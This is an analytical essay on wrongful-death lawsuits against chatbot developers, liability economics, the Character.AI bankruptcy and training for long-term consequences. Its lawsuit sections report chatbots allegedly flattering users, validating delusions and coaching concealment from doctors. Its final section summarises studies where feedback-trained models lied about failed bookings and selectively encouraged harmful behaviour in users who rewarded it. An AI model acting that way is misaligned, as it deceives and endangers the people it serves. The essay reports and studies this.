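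The fact that every case involved GPT-4o means little, because nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in early 2025 got that model by default. The timing is more informative, because GPT-4o had been the default for almost a year before April 2025, and we might expect some of the cases to come from that year if the risk had been constant. But ChatGPT was also gaining users very quickly, and the lawyers had a reason to pick similar cases, because they were asking the court to handle them together. The timing is therefore consistent with the other evidence that the 2025 updates made GPT-4o more dangerous, but it adds little to that evidence.

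On February 3, 2026, the court granted the request and coordinated twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages lawsuits that began in different counties, so a witness can answer questions once for all of them. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son.

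The order also paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to them. During the pause, the parties still had to discuss unfinished exchanges of documents, but nobody could ask a court to compel disclosure. Coordination therefore delayed the Raine case, the oldest, but it may eventually produce more information because twelve families can share the cost of going through OpenAI's records.

The proceeding included 19 lawsuits when Rachel Lanier was appointed co-lead counsel, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The Habib family sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists their complaint among 13 filed against the company in two days, eight of them by states. By December 1, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman,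 according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date appears to have been made public.

One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict product liability can make a company pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care, but it normally doesn't apply to services, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. According to National Law Review, a ruling for OpenAI on this point would settle the lawsuits. That may be too strong, because the families also claim negligence, which depends on what the company knew and did. Either kind of claim could reveal the same safety tests and internal warnings.

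Later cases can reveal different faults. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents sued on October 27, alleging that GPT-4o had designed a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. Their lawyers point out that users cannot override the OpenAI Model Spec's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. This difference was already visible in the published document, but Wan's death gives OpenAI a concrete reason to reconsider it.

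OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a model that it has since discontinued. OpenAI will find it harder to give the Habib family that reply, because the March 30 conversation took place 45 days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Mathias was almost certainly using a newer model by then. If the family's account is accurate, the problem outlasted the model blamed in most of the earlier lawsuits.

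### How long the lawsuits took

The table gives the dates for four deaths. Each number of days runs from the death.

| Case | Death | Lawsuit filed | First related safeguards announced on or after filing | Position on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | February 28, 2024 | October 22, 2024 (237 days) | October 22, 2024 (237 days) | Settlement disclosed January 7, 2026 (679 days) |
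| Raine | April 11, 2025 | August 26, 2025 (137 days) | August 26, 2025 (137 days) | Pending (599 days) |
| Carrier | July 2, 2025 | June 11, 2026 (344 days) | None known | Pending (517 days) |
| Habib | April 22, 2026 | October 14, 2026 (175 days) | None known | Pending (223 days) |

OpenAI has continued to change ChatGPT since June 2026, but none of the changes seems traceable to the Carrier or Habib lawsuits. In Alice Carrier's case, OpenAI had already made the most obvious correction by retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT 118 days before her mother sued.

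On average, these families sued 223 days after the death, compared with two years after the injury for the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed. The 223-day average understates how long families take to sue over chatbot deaths, because most deaths that might lead to a lawsuit are recent, whereas malpractice is an old field in which slow claims have had time to be filed. For a death on April 22, 2026, for example, the longest lag that could have been observed by December 1 was 223 days. California generally allows two years to bring a wrongful-death claim, so some families who will sue over deaths in 2025 and 2026 haven't done so yet, and the average is likely to rise.

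Some of the delay comes before a family suspects a chatbot. Focal News reports that Lebanese police examined Mathias Habib's devices and that his family had no information for three months. That is about half of the 175 days. A developer that waits for a complaint relies on a grieving relative to get into a locked phone, read thousands of messages and find a lawyer, possibly on another continent.

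A public finding takes much longer. On December 1, the Raine case had been pending for 462 days and no jury had heard it.

### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including a notice after an hour of use. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) says the post outlined safeguards the company hoped to improve, such as how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

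A company can't read a complaint, design a safeguard and announce it in an afternoon, so the timing of these changes doesn't show that the lawsuits produced them. Each company either already had the plans or knew in advance that a lawsuit or a newspaper story was coming. Character.AI said that it had recently added a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. OpenAI wrote that it had intended to say more after its next major update, but that recent heartbreaking cases had persuaded it to do so sooner. By that account, the deaths affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement more than what it was building.

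OpenAI had also made larger corrections before any family sued it over a death: the April rollback and, 19 days before the Raine lawsuit, the switch to GPT-5. After the lawsuit, it kept GPT-4o available to paying users for another 171 days, which suggests the case had not convinced it that the model was too dangerous to offer. But in September it started sending some sensitive conversations to other models, and on September 29, 34 days after the filing, it introduced parental controls. These let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The lawsuit plausibly made this feature a higher priority, since it concerned a teenager whose parents had known nothing.

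On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced a much bigger change. It would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. The app was built around such conversations, so this meant giving up part of its core business. The announcement came 372 days after Garcia sued and about five months after Judge Conway's ruling.

The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI in September, and California's SB 243 became law on October 13. On October 28, one day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its decision.

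These explanations are not fully independent of the lawsuit. Reporters wrote about Character.AI partly because Garcia had sued it, and her complaint gave them documents to quote. She and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. If legislators acted because of what these parents told them, the lawsuits contributed to the ban even if nobody at Character.AI considered what a jury might decide. But the parents could have spoken to reporters and senators without suing, so we can't attribute everything that followed to the lawsuits.

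A school shooting in Canada shows that publicity can prompt a developer to respond without a complaint. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that seven lawsuits filed on April 29 accuse OpenAI of failing to tell the authorities about the shooter, although it had flagged her account for planning gun violence. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, Altman had publicly apologized the week before the filings, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. Altman may have known that lawsuits were coming, but a school shooting makes headlines immediately, and the company could connect the attacker with an account it had already flagged. A developer may never learn of a suicide at home unless the family complains, so lawsuits probably add the most information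 about the cases that get the least attention.

My best guess is that the lawsuits made both companies announce protections sooner and focus them more on teenagers, but that work on some of them had already begun. Dated internal documents could resolve much of this. If OpenAI approved its plan for parental controls in June 2025, the Raine lawsuit did not create it, whereas a plan from September would make it more likely that the lawsuit did. Discovery might reveal those dates if the case isn't settled first.

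### Proving what a conversation caused

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says in its filing that he told the chatbot he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The company points to its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

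The earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to tell whether the chatbot contributed to the death. A person who has been in danger for years might have died without ever opening ChatGPT, and a few bad replies would be easy to blame afterward. But someone in that condition may also be the easiest to push further toward suicide. California law doesn't require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause of a death. The conduct must be a substantial factor, which it isn't if the death would have happened anyway.

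The defense based on the terms of use seems weaker, at least for deciding what the developer should do. If a teenager can open ChatGPT without a parent's consent and describe his plans to it for months, the terms aren't preventing the use they prohibit. A court might reduce or reject the family's claim because he breached the terms, but the developer would still need to fix the product.

Statistics can show that a chatbot is dangerous without showing that it caused any particular death. Suppose that among a million vulnerable people, 40 would die by suicide in a year if they used a safe model and 60 would die if they used a flawed one. The flawed model adds 20 deaths. If we know nothing else about the 60 people who died, the chance that the model made the difference for any one of them is

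$$\frac{60-40}{60} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. On these figures alone, each of the 60 families would lose, even though the model caused 20 of the deaths. A family could win on such figures only if the flawed model more than doubled the risk. A developer with the same figures would have an excellent reason to withdraw the model immediately.

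The calculation also assumes that the flawed model saved nobody. If it talked 10 of the original 40 people out of suicide, then it caused 30 of the 60 deaths, and the chance that it caused any given family's loss would be one in two. This is a real possibility, since some users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives.

In practice, a family has evidence about the particular person as well as averages. Suppose a student writes that he is about to tell his mother how he feels, the chatbot advises against it, and he stays silent. That exchange would raise the probability well above one in three. A conversation in which the student ignored everything the chatbot said would lower it. Courts will therefore need the whole history, including the messages neither side wants to quote. OpenAI also appeals to the whole history, saying that a full reading of Adam's conversations shows ChatGPT did not cause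 his death. Honest experts may still disagree after a full reading, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Adam with a different chatbot.

The Habib family offers evidence from outside the conversation. They say a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and identified prolonged philosophical discussions with the chatbot as a contributing factor. If so, OpenAI would find it much harder to use the defense it used against the Raines. But this account of the investigation comes from the family and its lawyers, and police can miss depression that a boy hid from everyone. Ruling out the obvious causes also doesn't prove that the chatbot was one.

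One set of conversations can raise more than one question about causation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second lawsuit because of the first. He refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If ChatGPT fed Soelberg's fear of his mother, it might have caused her death without causing his suicide, which could have resulted from guilt or fear of prison.

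The causal chain is even longer when a company is accused of staying silent. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in the Tumbler Ridge cases in November 2026 that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. If the court disagrees, the families will still have to show that the police would have taken a warning seriously and reached the shooter in time.

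## What a chatbot company and its staff stand to lose

A developer may be more careful if it could have to pay for a death, even before any court has ordered it to pay. How much more careful depends on the size of the award, the chance of having to pay it and how far off the payment is. One family's lawsuit may be only a minor threat to a large company, but the award may be more than a small company could ever pay.

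### What a distant award costs today

Let $S$ be the award, $q$ the chance that the company will have to pay it, and $t$ the delay in years. The discount rate, $d$, describes how much less the company cares about later payments. At a rate of 10%, a payment due next year weighs about 9% less than the same payment today. The penalty the company feels today is then

$$\frac{qS}{(1+d)^t}$$

Suppose bad advice from a chatbot causes $10 million of harm, and a court would award the same amount. The company has a 5% chance of paying, the payment would come in four years, and the discount rate is 10%:

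$$\frac{0.05 \times 10\text{ million}}{1.1^4} \approx 0.34\text{ million}$$

A 5% chance of paying for $10 million of harm gives the company an expected penalty of $0.5 million. The four-year delay reduces the present value of that penalty by about a third, to $0.34 million, or 3.4% of the harm. Doubling the chance of payment would raise this to $0.68 million, while removing the delay would raise it only to $0.5 million. A 5% chance is high compared with medicine, where roughly 11 in 1,000 negligent injuries appear to lead to a payment.

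The company may also lose users by avoiding the harm. Suppose a safeguard would prevent one such harm a year but make the chatbot less pleasant, so that 5,000 subscribers paying $20 a month leave. If we ignore what it costs to serve them, the company loses $1.2 million a year and saves $0.34 million in expected penalties. It therefore has a financial reason to skip a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of harm. The safeguard would save the company money only if fewer than about 1,400 subscribers left.

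The award would have to be about $293 million for the company to count it today as a loss of the full $10 million. Juries can increase an award with punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would have to be 28 times.

A company's chance of having to pay damages can change as more people sue. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother whose son was living in a residential treatment center said that Megan Garcia had given her the courage to bring her own case against Character.AI. A company that expects one lawsuit to encourage others risks losing more than the award in that case.

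Lawsuits also cost money well before anyone wins. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at BakerHostetler, note in *USA Trends and Developments* that a defendant that eventually wins on the law may still have to hand over extensive records of its design decisions and testing. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of being sued and, win or lose, would spend $3 million on its defense after two years. That adds about $0.25 million to the penalty it feels today, almost as much as the award does. Ulmer and his co-authors add that fear of an unpredictable verdict can push a company to settle even when it would probably win.

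### When the company cannot pay

A company that cannot pay in full the damages it may owe is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages deters it less. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. A $100,000 judgment would deter them no more than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a chatbot startup has $30 million and its product could cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of that harm from 4% to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm by $3 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the startup can lose at most $30 million, so the safeguard saves it only $0.9 million in expected damages. If it considers nothing else, it won't buy the safeguard.

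This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the startup pays for the harm even if it had the safeguard. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. If a court would accept the safeguard as proper care, buying it removes the entire 4% chance of losing $30 million, which is worth $1.2 million, so the startup buys it. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence. Strict liability may be easier for a family to prove, but it may do less to make a poorly funded developer careful. Negligence loses this advantage if courts can't tell what proper care is, and they may struggle to do so while developers are still working out how to test for sycophancy.

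A company that is running out of money has even less to fear. If it expects to close in two years, it doesn't expect to pay damages that are due in four.

### The sale of Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The deal came about six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued.

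On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it sells assets or reorganizes its debts. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

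Legal risk contributed to the failure. According to court papers described in iXBT's *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), lawsuits and regulation had scared off potential buyers and investors. But the company also blamed the high cost of developing AI entertainment, and a business with such large losses might have failed even without the lawsuits.

Disney had begun taking over Character.AI's most valuable parts in September. It hired 66 of the 86 employees and expected to pay them a total of $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It also offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to much of the technology, including tools for moderating conversations and estimating users' ages. Mathur, in *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*, reports that Disney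 insisted on completing the deal through bankruptcy because the startup's cash was shrinking and its legal risks were growing. Under a draft court order, Character.AI would keep its liabilities and the deal would not count as a merger.

The $180 million matters because it goes to the employees, and creditors cannot claim an engineer's future salary at Disney. They could have claimed the purchase price if Disney had bought the whole company for $200 million. John Newman, a law professor and former Federal Trade Commission official, makes a similar criticism in TecnoAndroid's *Character.AI in bancarotta*. He says corporate law developed over decades to stop buyers from taking all of a company's assets and none of its liabilities, and that this deal avoids those protections. But employees of a failing company are free to look for other jobs, and Disney is paying for work they have not yet done.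 The families might have received no more if the staff had left for ten different employers.

Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, reported in November that an affiliate of the investment firm Octave had made a baseline offer of $10 million for the app. On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by Octave, had won with a bid of $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* adds that Disney won the technology license for the expected $20 million. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reported that state attorneys general had asked to postpone the hearing by a week.

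### What the bankruptcy means for claimants

Filing for bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. For instance, when the voice-generation company Lovo filed in May 2026, a judge halted a lawsuit by a group of voice actors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). People with claims must then seek a share of the company's money. Lenders with collateral and the professionals handling the bankruptcy are generally paid first, and injured families share what remains with other ordinary creditors.

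The two Character.AI sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash before these expenses. If $30 million remained for $90 million of ordinary claims, a family owed $10 million would receive about $3.3 million. States can usually continue lawsuits that protect the public, but they can't simply collect penalties ahead of other creditors. Kentucky, for example, sued the company in January 2026, alleging that an app marketed as harmless entertainment encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Character.AI disputes the states' account of its safety.

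The families who agreed to settle in January may be in a stronger position because Google, which has plenty of money, was part of the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much each defendant agreed to pay or whether the families have received it.

People whose harm appears late may have the weakest position, because a bankruptcy court sets a deadline for claims. For example, a teenager who talked to a Character.AI chatbot throughout 2025 might become seriously ill in 2027. By the time the family connected the illness with the app, the deadline might have passed and other creditors might have received the money.

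The bankruptcy could also make it harder to learn from such a case. Most of the people who knew how the app worked now work at Disney, though some agreed to help run it for five months. If a family complains to the app's new owner in 2027, its staff may not know why the original company trained a model the way it did. The state attorneys general say that bidders received information about the company's safety failures that nobody has shared with the court.

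The attorneys general of 42 states and territories opposed selling chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The company now says no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but someone would have to preserve their conversations as evidence for families who might still bring a claim.

### What OpenAI could afford

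OpenAI could survive awards that would bankrupt a startup. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in twenty paid $20 a month, subscriptions alone would bring in $9.6 billion a year. An award of $10 million in each of the 33 coordinated cases would total $330 million, or less than two weeks of that income. OpenAI could compensate the families, but the threat of paying them might not change its decisions much.

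Lawsuits by state governments could increase the threat. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), the eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also allege that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence. In the Raine case, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death.

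By suing over deception, a state can avoid some of the difficulty of proving what a conversation caused. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, the statement could be deceptive whether or not a particular teenager was harmed. States can often seek a penalty for each violation, and a penalty of $1,000 for each of 500,000 misled households would total $500 million.

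The states also have several chances to win because they are suing in nine separate state courts. If each state had a 10% chance and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would win. But the eight October complaints have the same lawyers and share large identical passages, so an argument that fails in Iowa could easily fail in Kansas too, which would make the chance of at least one win lower than 61%.

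States can obtain far more than individuals by suing social media companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them. Geo News (2026) reports that in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

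A settlement as large as Meta's would equal almost two years of the subscription income estimated above for OpenAI, so the risk of one could affect how the company trains its models. Even a 5% chance of paying $18 billion in four years would be equivalent to a penalty of about $615 million today. But by the time Meta settled, thousands of people and many public bodies had sued social media companies, and the harm had been building for years. One of the plaintiffs who settled with Meta in October 2026 was 18 and said she had started using social media apps at about nine. If lawsuits over chatbots develop the same way, the largest penalties may come long after the conversations that caused the harm.

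### Which people could lose something

When a company pays, the people who made the decision don't necessarily lose anything. The Raine family named Sam Altman as a defendant, and the title of a later case, *Turner-Scott*, also lists him. But an executive isn't personally liable merely because the company caused harm. The plaintiff generally has to show that the executive took part in the wrongful conduct, for example by ordering a release despite a specific warning about its danger.

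Even when executives are sued personally, the company may pay. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to indemnify executives, or reimburse their legal costs and damages, if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, though these policies often exclude claims for bodily injury. These arrangements protect an executive's savings but not their time or reputation.

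ABC17 News reported that Shazeer and De Freitas joined the January settlement of Garcia's case, but we don't know whether either paid anything personally.

Indemnity is worth less when the company is bankrupt, because an executive has to wait with other creditors to be reimbursed. Disney and the former Character.AI employees had negotiated releases from legal claims, but Realtid reports that the judge didn't approve them and may rule on them later. The employees are therefore somewhat more exposed to lawsuits than they had hoped, although a family would still need evidence that a particular person had done something wrong.

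Employees can also lose money through their shares. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so Character.AI's shareholders may receive little or nothing from a company that was worth $1 billion in 2023. This loss has little to do with who was responsible, because an engineer who spent two years making the app safer loses as much per share as one who made it more addictive.

Nobody needs a license to train a chatbot, so no licensing board can bar someone from the work. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former chief executive, became Disney's first chief technology officer, and Disney's planned payments to the 66 employees average about $0.9 million per person per year. This doesn't mean that any of them should have lost their careers. Some probably worked on the safeguards that Disney wanted to license, and their experience could help Disney avoid the same mistakes. But if one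 of them had repeatedly ignored warnings that children were in danger, only an employer's judgment would have kept that person from doing similar work elsewhere. A careless therapist may also have to answer to a licensing board.

### The duty to warn

Therapists can also be liable for staying silent about a client's threat to somebody else. California's Supreme Court established this liability in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The patient killed her about two months later.

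The court held that therapists who recognize, or should recognize, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as calling the police or warning the intended victim. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against people whom the therapist can reasonably identify.

OpenAI took the position in the Tumbler Ridge cases in November 2026 that it should not have this duty, Field reported. There are good arguments for that position. A therapist has professional training, sees a limited number of clients and can ask what they meant. OpenAI would have to rely on software that also flags many harmless people, and sending the police to their homes could be dangerous. Users might also stop confiding in ChatGPT. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* had a similar worry, that patients would avoid therapy.

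These arguments are less persuasive once the company has found a serious threat. OpenAI had already flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for planning gun violence. A court could impose a narrower duty that begins only when an employee has read a conversation and considers the threat credible. This duty would require far fewer reports than a duty to act on every automatic warning.

But a duty that begins when an employee reads a conversation gives the company a reason to avoid reviewing conversations. A therapist has to hear what a client says, whereas a company can choose how many flagged conversations its staff review. The duty might therefore make people less safe unless the law also required some review. The duty would also do nothing for the café owner, or for a person whose chatbot encouraged their despair, because it protects only other people whom the user might harm.

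Pennsylvania has used the rules for professionals in another way. It sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* says the case concerns a fake medical license a chatbot generated. A person who trusts advice because it seems to come from a licensed doctor has been misled even if the advice is correct.

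Under this approach, a company could solve the legal problem without improving the advice. If a character called "Doctor" tells a user to stop taking a drug, the company could rename it "Wellness Friend" and add a notice that it has no license. The character may then comply with the law while giving the same dangerous answer. The notice might make some users more skeptical, but a lonely teenager who has spoken with the character every night for months may give it little attention.

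### Whether liability is a good way to make chatbots safer

People can sue over a harm that lawmakers did not predict. A regulator writing rules for chatbots in 2022 would probably not have thought to forbid a personalized schedule for stopping epilepsy medication. Bowen Wan's parents could still sue after her death, although they must prove that the chatbot contributed to it. Liability also leaves the developer, which knows most about its own product, to find the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

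Customers can't be relied on to avoid sycophantic chatbots, because they may enjoy the flattery and pay for it for months before it harms them. This weakens one argument against relying on lawsuits, which is that customers already avoid unsafe products. That argument holds fairly well for a toaster that catches fire, because the danger is easy to see and nobody wants it.

The cost of lawsuits is a stronger objection. In a survey of accident law, Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the parties' time and the running of the courts as part of that cost. In the malpractice claims studied by Studdert and colleagues, only a little over half of the money reached patients. A public fund could probably compensate injured users at lower cost, but it would give developers little reason to improve unless careless developers had to contribute more.

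Liability could also make a chatbot too cautious. If a reply about suicide might lead to a $10 million award and a refusal almost never does, a company has a reason to make its model refuse. Someone who needed to talk at night would then get only a phone number, and would have difficulty suing over a helpful conversation that never took place. The company would therefore pay for much more of the harm caused by bad replies than of the harm caused by refusals. Doctors practicing defensive medicine respond to a similar imbalance.

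Regulation avoids some of these problems. A rule requiring every companion chatbot to pass a test of long conversations applies equally to rich and nearly bankrupt companies, and it applies before anyone is hurt. But Shavell points out that such rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge. He adds that a company following the rules doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may still expand a risky business too far. If a chatbot passes the test but harms one user in a million, regulation alone gives the company no reason to consider that harm when it adds another 100 million users.

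Shavell (2005) also considers requiring judgment-proof companies to hold a minimum amount of money or buy liability insurance, and notes that both requirements could improve victims' chances of compensation. But a $100 million minimum would keep a careful startup out of the market even if its chatbot was likely to cause only $100,000 of harm a year, and would barely affect OpenAI.

Insurance is more flexible because safer companies can pay lower premiums. But companies with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the startup with $30 million insured itself against $100 million in damages, 70% of its premium would cover damages it could never have paid anyway. Requiring insurance by law would solve that problem, but Shavell warns that full insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe what it does. An insurer could easily check whether an app verifies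 its users' ages, but to find out how heavily a developer rewards approval during training, it would need records that even the families suing OpenAI may have to fight to obtain.

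## Training a model to anticipate later consequences

A court can make a developer pay only after someone has been hurt, but a good financial adviser acts much earlier. She declines to praise the café owner's plan because she foresees the loss. She may never have lost a client's money herself, but her training and her colleagues' mistakes have taught her how such plans tend to end.

A developer could try to build similar restraint into a model in three ways:

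- Later outcomes: it rewards replies according to what eventually happened to the users who received them.
- Simulated outcomes: it rewards replies according to what a computer model predicts would happen.
- Written standards: it describes good conduct in advance, such as pointing out a fatal flaw in a budget, and trains and tests the model against the description.

### What immediate reactions teach

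*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or questioned whether the user really wanted to go.

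In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from clues in their personal descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. An employee who read 100 random conversations would find about two harmful ones and might dismiss them as flukes.

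Real users often give no such clues. Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied what happens when a model can't tell who wants flattery in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of those users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. The forum's readers had found half of the posters at fault.

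Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation. Explicitly asking to be told if they were wrong made little difference for posters. In the runs where a quarter or half of the users sought validation, the model sided with at-fault posters about 13 points more often than before, and about 11 points more often when they had made that request. The café owner could therefore ask for an honest opinion and get flattery because other users had enjoyed it.

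When the researchers stated what each user wanted during training, the model became selective, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault. A chatbot that remembers a lot about its users might flatter more selectively than one that doesn't, which would make the problem harder to find. But both experiments used simulated users and small models, so they show that this kind of training can produce selective flattery, but not how often commercial chatbots do it.

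Meta has tested approval training on real people. Han and colleagues compared versions of its chatbot trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted heart reactions, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where it may take a long time to learn that a reply was harmful.

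Meta was more cautious in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers concluded that predictions of users' reactions were "unsuitable for direct optimization". People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and tended not to give one when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. Training on thumbs-up would therefore favor long answers over questions, and an adviser that stops asking questions is unlikely to find out how little the café owner has saved.

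Meta's main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the company judged each new version by how much people used it in a seven-day test. The most successful version increased the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Meta therefore didn't replace users' reactions with a measure of their welfare, and a seven-day test is too short to show how a decision such as leasing a café turns out.

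### Waiting for the outcome

Advertisers face a milder version of this problem, because a customer may see an advertisement today and buy something weeks later. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendations, describes methods that estimate the eventual result from early behavior. The system is trained on past cases where both are known, then predicts the result in new cases. A chatbot developer could do the same. For example, it might find that café owners who set aside a cash reserve in their first month were much more likely to stay in business. It could then reward replies that led people to build a reserve, without waiting to see which cafés closed.

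To find that pattern, though, the developer would need many past conversations with known outcomes, and nobody tells OpenAI which users later went bankrupt. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

Knowing an outcome doesn't show which reply caused it, but researchers can work this out in a simulation. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models ran simulated businesses in which a decision could affect results much later. For training, the researchers restored a business to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, then ran four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. If one continuation earned more than another, the difference came from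 the model's decisions. Developers can't make the same comparison for the café owner because they can't go back to January and try the candid reply.

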